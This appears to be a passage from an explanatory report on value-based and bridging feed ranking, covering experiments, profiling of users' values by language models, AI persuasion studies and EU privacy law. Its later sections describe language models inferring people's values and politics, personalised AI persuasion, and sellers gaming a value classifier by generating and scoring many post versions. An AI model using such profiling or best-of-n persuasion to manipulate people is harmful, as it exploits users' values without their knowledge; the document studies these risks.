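*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024; final version April 2026) tested bridging between liberals and conservatives. A group of 497 Americans voted in 2023 on 72 short arguments about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were predictions, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. Another 995 people gave their views on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after reading three arguments on each topic.

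Chance decided how the three arguments were chosen:

- at random
- by total votes, up or down
- by upvotes from the reader's own political side, which the researchers call personalised engagement
- by the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes (bridging)
- by upvotes from the other side plus "passes" from the reader's own, to surface points that the reader's side tends to overlook (which they call intelligence-based ranking)

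The researchers then repeatedly drew groups of 100 people from each condition and compared them. The table shows how often a group with the column's ranking did better than a group with the row's ranking, where 50% would mean no difference. More consensus means views on the matters of opinion moved closer together.

| Compared with | Bridging: more consensus | Intelligence-based: more accurate group average | Intelligence-based: more accurate individuals |
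|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Total votes | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Random choice | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – | – |
| Bridging | – | 57% | 59% |

Bridging produced more consensus than personalised engagement ranking but less than choosing arguments at random. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* quotes Burton as saying that bridging increased consensus "in some cases", which is true but leaves out the comparison with random selection. The article also reports that intelligence-based ranking beat engagement-based ranking on accuracy, but it beat only the personalised kind. Ranking by total votes did far better on accuracy, even though readers found those posts the least civil.

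Personalised engagement ranking showed people the posts their own side liked. Readers rated these posts the most insightful, but ended up with less consensus and less accurate beliefs than under any other ranking. If the same holds for feeds ranked by values, people may be very satisfied with a feed that misleads them, and asking them whether they like it won't reveal the problem.

The result on consensus rests on only nine arguments, because everyone in the bridging condition read the same three per topic. A different nine might have reversed it. The thousands of groups were all drawn from the same 200 or so people per condition, so the number of groups doesn't make the sample any larger. The bridging formula was also crude because it ranked posts by balance alone. About 60% of the voters described themselves as liberal, so unless the researchers corrected for this, a post that everyone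 liked would have looked unbalanced. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) reports that the effects varied by topic and that neither alternative was best everywhere.

Evidence from real feeds is no stronger. In the six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues, the algorithm that chose political posts for their appeal to both parties had no statistically significant effect on polarization by itself. It was also the only one of the five algorithms that reduced the time people spent on X.

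### What bridging leaves out

Posts about some subjects rarely win approval from both sides. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues applied a simple form of bridging to 70 million links shared on Facebook. The links at the top came from better sources, but links about controversial topics moved down. A cake recipe, for example, will nearly always rank above an article about abortion. Ranking posts within each topic could prevent this, by comparing articles about abortion only with one another.

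*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) warns that bridging, which favours posts that people on opposing sides approve of, may promote bland posts and hold back the dissent and protest that a democracy needs. A campaign for an unpopular minority's rights, for example, may have no support from the other side for years. People can also game a feed that ranks posts by values. If it rewards curiosity, they can phrase their contempt as a question.

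### Who sets the limits?

Both remedies overrule the user. A cap lets people choose only within a band based on the population, so it restricts people with unusual values most. A monk who wants a feed mostly about tradition gets a third of what he asked for, and a woman who left a strict religious community has to see two posts per hundred about the life she left. Bridging gives users no say over which opposing posts they see, since other people's votes decide. It also requires the platform to know which group each voter belongs to.

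Jahanbakhsh and colleagues would have the public set the cap through voting or some other democratic method. That is better than leaving it to a chief executive, but a majority could vote for a narrow band that suits its own values. A band based on users worldwide would also allow a different amount of tradition from one based on users in Sweden. Governments might take a minimum that guarantees everybody a few posts about societal security and raise it, a few percentage points at a time, until it became a quota for official messages. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recognise the danger that platforms or governments could use value ranking to force values on people.

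*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) argues that bridging avoids overt control by platforms or governments because it relies on crowd votes. But somebody still has to choose the formula and the groups. Grouping people by party finds posts that Democrats and Republicans both like, and those may all express achievement. Grouping them by how much they value tradition would pick different posts, and 19 values allow many possible groupings.

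A platform could instead show users a gauge, such as "your feed contains less tradition than 95% of feeds", with a button that adds a few well-liked posts about tradition. Users would keep all their control over the feed. The gauge would probably do little for people who are happy in a bubble, since they have the least reason to press the button.

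## Could knowledge of a person's values be used to manipulate them?

Software that ranks a feed by a user's values needs a record of those values, called a value profile. Someone else could use the profile to influence the user. They would first have to obtain it, or infer one from what the user writes and likes, and then write a message that fits the profile and get the user to see the message. Even then, the message might not change the user's mind.

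Appealing to someone's values isn't always manipulation. A doctor appeals to a devoted grandfather's values by telling him that giving up smoking would mean more years with his grandchildren, and the grandfather probably wouldn't object. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, worry about appeals that bypass people's critical reflection or exploit their vulnerabilities.

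### Guessing what someone values

Much of the public fear of profiling dates from 2018, when newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, mostly through a personality quiz that their friends had taken. The company told clients that it could target voters by personality. Britain's data protection regulator later found that some of the company's staff had doubted its models. There is no good evidence that the targeting changed votes.

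Predicting people's values is hard but possible. *On Predicting Personal Values of Social Media Users using Community-Specific Language Features* (Silva, Lo and Lim, 2020) uses 383,335 Facebook posts from 125 students in Singapore who had filled in a survey of Schwartz's values. The researchers trained a model to tell students in the top half for a group of values from those in the bottom half. Given one student from each half, the model ranked them correctly 72% of the time for hedonism and 87% for self-transcendence. A commercial IBM tool scored 47% and 59%, about as good as guessing. But the researchers chose some of the model's settings by what worked best on these same students, so it would probably do worse with new people.

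Language models can now try to infer a person's values from their chats without special training. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with an AI companion for a month. A language model then used the chats to predict each person's answers to the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Its predictions matched the person's own answers exactly 30% of the time and were within one point on the six-point scale 64% of the time.

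The model's scores for whole values correlated with people's own at about 0.58. Some of this correlation may come from priorities that most people share, since a model that guessed "caring high, dominance low" for everybody would often be right. A persuader needs to know how one person differs from another, and the model was much worse at that. Its agreement with people's answers, measured by a form of kappa that gives credit for near misses, averaged only 0.25 across the 19 values.

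The model also assumed that people didn't care about values they hadn't mentioned. One man had never mentioned national security in his chats, so the model gave him 2 out of 6 on an item where he had given himself 5. It took another participant's cheap kebab lunch as a sign of not caring about wealth. When the first man read the model's explanation, he began to doubt his own answer. An inferred profile could therefore influence people directly, for example if a platform used it to set their sliders and told them these were their values.

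Political allegiance is easier to guess. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o Reddit users' comments on non-political subjects and asked which party they supported. It reached an F1 of 0.80, where guessing would give 0.5. But these users were popular commenters in strongly partisan forums, and were probably easier to identify than most people. On Debate.org, where users had stated their party, the F1 was 0.69. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT models guessed people's personalities from their Facebook posts, and the guesses correlated with people's own answers at only about 0.3.

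Using several models doesn't solve the problem, because they can share the same mistakes. In *Value Faces*, the average profiles that 12 models inferred for each type of relationship correlated at 0.81, but this doesn't show that the profiles were right. People also present themselves differently in different relationships, so a profile based on messages to colleagues may not describe how someone behaves with family.

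A persuader who obtained a person's self-reported values would avoid much of this guesswork. In another part of the study by Yun and colleagues, a language model answered questions in each participant's place, and the participant rated the answers from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Answers based only on the person's 19 survey scores averaged 4.7, compared with 4.9 for answers based on a month of chats and 3.5 for answers based on random values. So a persuader could learn nearly as much about someone from 19 leaked scores as from a month of private chats. Slider settings would be less useful than survey scores, since people also use sliders to get topics they like.

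### Does it help to fit the message to the person?

Moral reframing means arguing for a position in terms of the listener's values. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh cite an experiment in which conservatives and moderates gave more support to progressive economic policies when the researchers framed them in terms of patriotism, family and tradition. People rarely reframe arguments this way without prompting, even when they could win a cash prize for being persuasive, but a language model will do it on request.

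Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh looked for something similar on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. GPT-4o-mini scored the values that both sides expressed in conversations about 135 posts. By the end of successful conversations, the two sides' values tended to be closer. Each extra standard deviation of distance at the end was associated with about 32% lower odds of a delta. Distance in the opening exchange made no clear difference.

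This fits the idea that good persuaders adapt to the other person's values. But the researchers scored both people over the whole conversation, so it may also be that people start to talk like the persuader as they are won over.

Experiments with language models give moral reframing less support. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points out of 100. Models told to use moral reframing moved them less, and models told to offer facts and evidence moved them most, by 10.6 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

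Other experiments tested whether information about a person helps a model persuade them. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than unmatched ones. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, got a similar result with political advertisements matched to personality.

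The best-known study is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated a social or political question online for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The table shows how each type of opponent changed the odds that participants would agree more with the other side, compared with a human opponent without this information.

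| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2% includes any advantage GPT-4 has over people even without personal data. Comparing the last row with the row above it isolates the effect of the data, and gives 48.7% higher odds. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant because of a calculation error. In the *Author Correction* (2026), the confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data may have helped a great deal or not at all.

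Several other studies found little or no benefit. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages GPT-4 tailored to people's personal attributes were no more persuasive than its generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage either. In the much larger British experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included details such as age and party. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, about a twentieth of the effect of a conversation with the basic instruction.

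### Why the experiments disagree

Sample size explains part of the disagreement. Salvi and colleagues held only 150 debates with each type of opponent, too few to tell a small benefit from a large one. Hackenburg and colleagues had a large enough sample to measure an effect of less than half a point. The two results are compatible if personal data makes persuasion slightly more effective.

Personal data may also have been more useful in the debates because Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at a time, which may have made choosing the most relevant argument more important. The British participants could chat for up to ten turns, long enough for a model to present a lot of evidence. They could also reveal what they cared about as they talked, so even a model without personal data could adapt to them. Adapting during a conversation can't explain why Hackenburg and Margetts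 found no benefit, because they tested single messages.

Studies also differ in what they count as persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) lists measures ranging from how effective a message seems to whether people act on it. People may rate a message that suits them as more convincing without changing their minds. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agree that their result doesn't rule out a benefit from tailoring messages, since they tested one model and one way of prompting it.

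Bad guesses can make tailoring worse than useless. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), tailored appeals for charity raised more than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. The expected benefit of tailoring is therefore:

expected benefit = (chance the profile is right × gain from a good fit) − (chance it is wrong × loss from a bad fit)

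Suppose a message that fits a person's values scores 1 point higher than a generic message, and one that fits badly scores 2 points lower. A persuader whose profiles are right 80% of the time gains 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points on average. At 60%, the average is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so a generic message would do better.

Matching messages to a person's priorities among Schwartz's 19 values might work better than matching them to age or party, but none of these experiments tried it. A model can also persuade without knowing much about its target. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 beat human persuaders at getting people to choose a particular proposal, although humans had done better at an earlier task that required planning what to reveal to a target whose state of mind was hidden. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large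 Language Models* (2026), chatbots moved views on immigration about one and a half times as far as short videos of human advocates did.

### Letting the feed find the audience

Advertisers and political campaigns usually need data about people to decide who should see which message. A value-ranked feed could do this matching for them without revealing who those people are. Suppose a company wants a town to vote for a new casino. It publishes one post about jobs that would keep families in the town, another about money for the police and a third about a new children's ward. The feed ranks the first post higher for people who have turned up the setting for tradition, the second for those who chose societal security and the third for those who chose caring.

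All three posts might be true, but few people would see more than one, so they might not notice if the company made conflicting promises. A public archive of each organisation's posts would make these conflicts easier to spot. Engagement ranking already does some of this matching, because it learns which posts people like, but value weights would make the matching more direct.

The same matching could help people understand those they disagree with. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh suggest that feeds could favour opposing arguments that appeal to values the reader already holds. A ranking formula can't distinguish these arguments from the casino's posts, because both score high on the reader's values.

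A single post would probably have a small effect on political opinions. The 0.43 points came from conversations that lasted nine minutes on average, while people may scroll past a post in seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that conversations persuaded people 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model, and about two fifths of one model's effect in conversation remained a month later. A chatbot that replies to people under a post may therefore be more dangerous than the post.

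Averages also provide little information about the people most at risk. A betting company could use value profiles to find people who rank stimulation high and personal security low, and send them all the same advertisement. Even if the advertisement had no effect on most of them, it could seriously harm a few who have trouble controlling their gambling. The experiments on tailored messages didn't test this kind of targeting.

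### Writing to please the classifier

People who post for a living would have a reason to write posts that the classifier scores highly. Suppose a user weights caring at 1 and tradition at 0.5. A plain advertisement for an investment course scores 0 for both values. The seller then adds that they are sharing the course because their grandmother taught them to look after people. If the post now scores 4 for caring and 3 for tradition, its total is 5.5, and it outranks a volunteer's post that scores 5 for caring and 0 for tradition.

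The seller only has to know which values are popular, and needs no information about individual users. In the slider experiment, the popular values were mostly about other people's welfare. Bernstein and colleagues warn that there is always a gap between a value and what an algorithm measures in its place. Exploiting such a gap is called reward hacking.

Language models would make this kind of manipulation easier. Hackenburg and colleagues had models generate at least 12 possible replies at each turn, then used the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This made the open-source models they tested 2.3 points more persuasive. A seller could use the same method to write a dozen versions of a post, score them with a copy of the classifier and publish the one with the highest score.

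Keeping the classifier secret would make it harder to fool, but would also stop outsiders from checking how the feed works. Bernstein and colleagues raise this trade-off without settling it. A platform could instead use feedback from readers. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest a button for marking posts that match one's values, which would help refine a user's settings. The button could also help detect manipulation. If a post scores 5 for caring but people who asked for caring rarely press the button, the author may have fooled the classifier. Sellers could respond by using fake accounts to press it.

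Nobody yet knows how bad the problem would be. The people who wrote the posts in the re-ranking experiments weren't writing for a value classifier, so their posts were probably more sincere than posts would be if a large platform adopted the method.

### Who would set everyone's weights?

A platform or government that controls a feed's ranking can promote a value to everyone, without profiling users or tailoring messages to them. On X, re-ranking hostile posts slightly changed people's feelings about the opposing political party, mostly without their noticing.

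Once a platform can promote any value, somebody has to decide which ones, a problem Bernstein and colleagues call "Pandora's Feed". They still think platforms should promote values openly, so that people can debate the choices. They acknowledge that the choices are hard, even for a goal as popular as a healthy democracy. TikTok has said it wants to be "the last happy corner of the internet", which could mean showing fewer political posts, and Meta has said that amplifying politics isn't the goal of Threads, its rival to X. Either policy might make conversation more pleasant but leave people less informed.

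Political theorists also disagree about what a democracy needs. Jürgen Habermas stressed public spaces where citizens debate. Nancy Fraser replied that marginalised groups lack equal access to these spaces and must form their own. Engagement ranking can help members of these groups find one another, but it can also help people who want to harass them. A platform that promoted civil posts in everyone's feed might reduce the harassment, or it might bury these groups' angry posts about how others treat them.

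Promoting a value can also backfire. Bernstein and colleagues cite research finding that households in Protestant cultures now carry the highest debts, even though Protestant societies historically disapproved of debt. They therefore want platforms to keep measuring how a change in ranking affects users and society.

The First Amendment might prevent the US government from having any say in a feed's values, but an autocratic government would face no such obstacle. Stanford HAI's summary raises this danger and again proposes making the feed's values explicit as a first step. That would do little good where people can't safely object. Bernstein and colleagues also suggest combining public participation with a bill of rights, which could protect minorities from values a majority wants to impose.

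Giving users sliders wouldn't remove this power, because most people would keep the platform's defaults.

### Weights that users can see

Weights that users set themselves offer some protection, because a platform doesn't have to infer them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point out that explicit settings don't require continuous monitoring of what people do. But they say their system could also learn the weights implicitly, so a platform could adopt the same ranking formula without asking users to set them.

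Sliders also show only the weights that the platform chooses to reveal. Suppose a user sets caring to 1 and leaves everything else at 0, but the platform secretly adds a weight of 0.5 for societal security. A post about a burglary that scores 6 for security gets 3 points and outranks a post that scores 2 for caring, while the security slider still shows 0. An auditor who had the posts, their scores and the user's weights could recalculate the order and notice that it didn't match the feed. This is a strong reason to publish the classifier, even though publishing it would make the feed easier to game.

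Users could also keep their profiles on their own devices. The platform would send a few hundred posts with their value scores, and the user's phone would apply the weights, so a leak at the company would not expose users' slider settings. But Alexandria has OpenAI's model score posts only for the values a user has chosen, so the requests reveal those values. Scoring every post for every value would hide the user's choices but cost more. On Bluesky, the people who run custom feeds would have to store each user's weights on their own servers, unless the user's app did the ranking.

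Even if a person's values profile were perfectly private, a platform could still build its own from the posts they like and repost. On X, these posts match people's values moderately well.

### What European law covers

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts the use of personal data that reveals political opinions or "religious or philosophical beliefs". A company generally needs the person's explicit consent or must meet another of the article's exceptions. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the restrictions can also cover data that reveals such information indirectly. They would therefore probably apply to a profile that shows strong support for tradition, inferred from posts about church.

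It is less clear whether Article 9 of the GDPR covers a high score for hedonism or achievement, which may reflect taste or ambition rather than philosophical belief. If it doesn't, the GDPR's ordinary rules still apply, which let people object to profiling for direct marketing but don't always require consent. Article 9 also has an exception for data that people have "manifestly made public", and a company might argue that this includes the beliefs in their public posts. That argument seems weaker for values that a model inferred and the person never stated.

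The Digital Services Act goes further for advertising. Under Article 26, platforms may not show people advertisements based on profiling that uses the kinds of sensitive data listed in Article 9 of the GDPR, even with their consent. Article 28 bans all advertising based on profiling to users whom the platform knows to be minors. These bans cover only paid advertisements, so they wouldn't stop the casino company's ordinary posts from reaching people who had turned up caring in their feeds. A platform that secretly added a weight on societal security would probably breach its duty to explain the main parameters of its feed, but a regulator would first have to discover the weight.

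The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. A campaign can use personal data to target online political advertisements only if the data came from the person and the person consented specifically to its use for political advertising. The regulation bans outright any profiling based on sensitive data. Advertisements must carry a label showing who paid for them and whether they were targeted.

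These rules would make it hard to buy political ads that target people's inferred values. But they don't cover opinions that people express in a personal capacity, so a campaign's supporters can still post arguments that appeal to tradition or caring. Google and Meta responded to the regulation by ending political advertising on their services in the EU. Campaigns there now depend more on unpaid posts, and the ranking algorithm determines who sees them.
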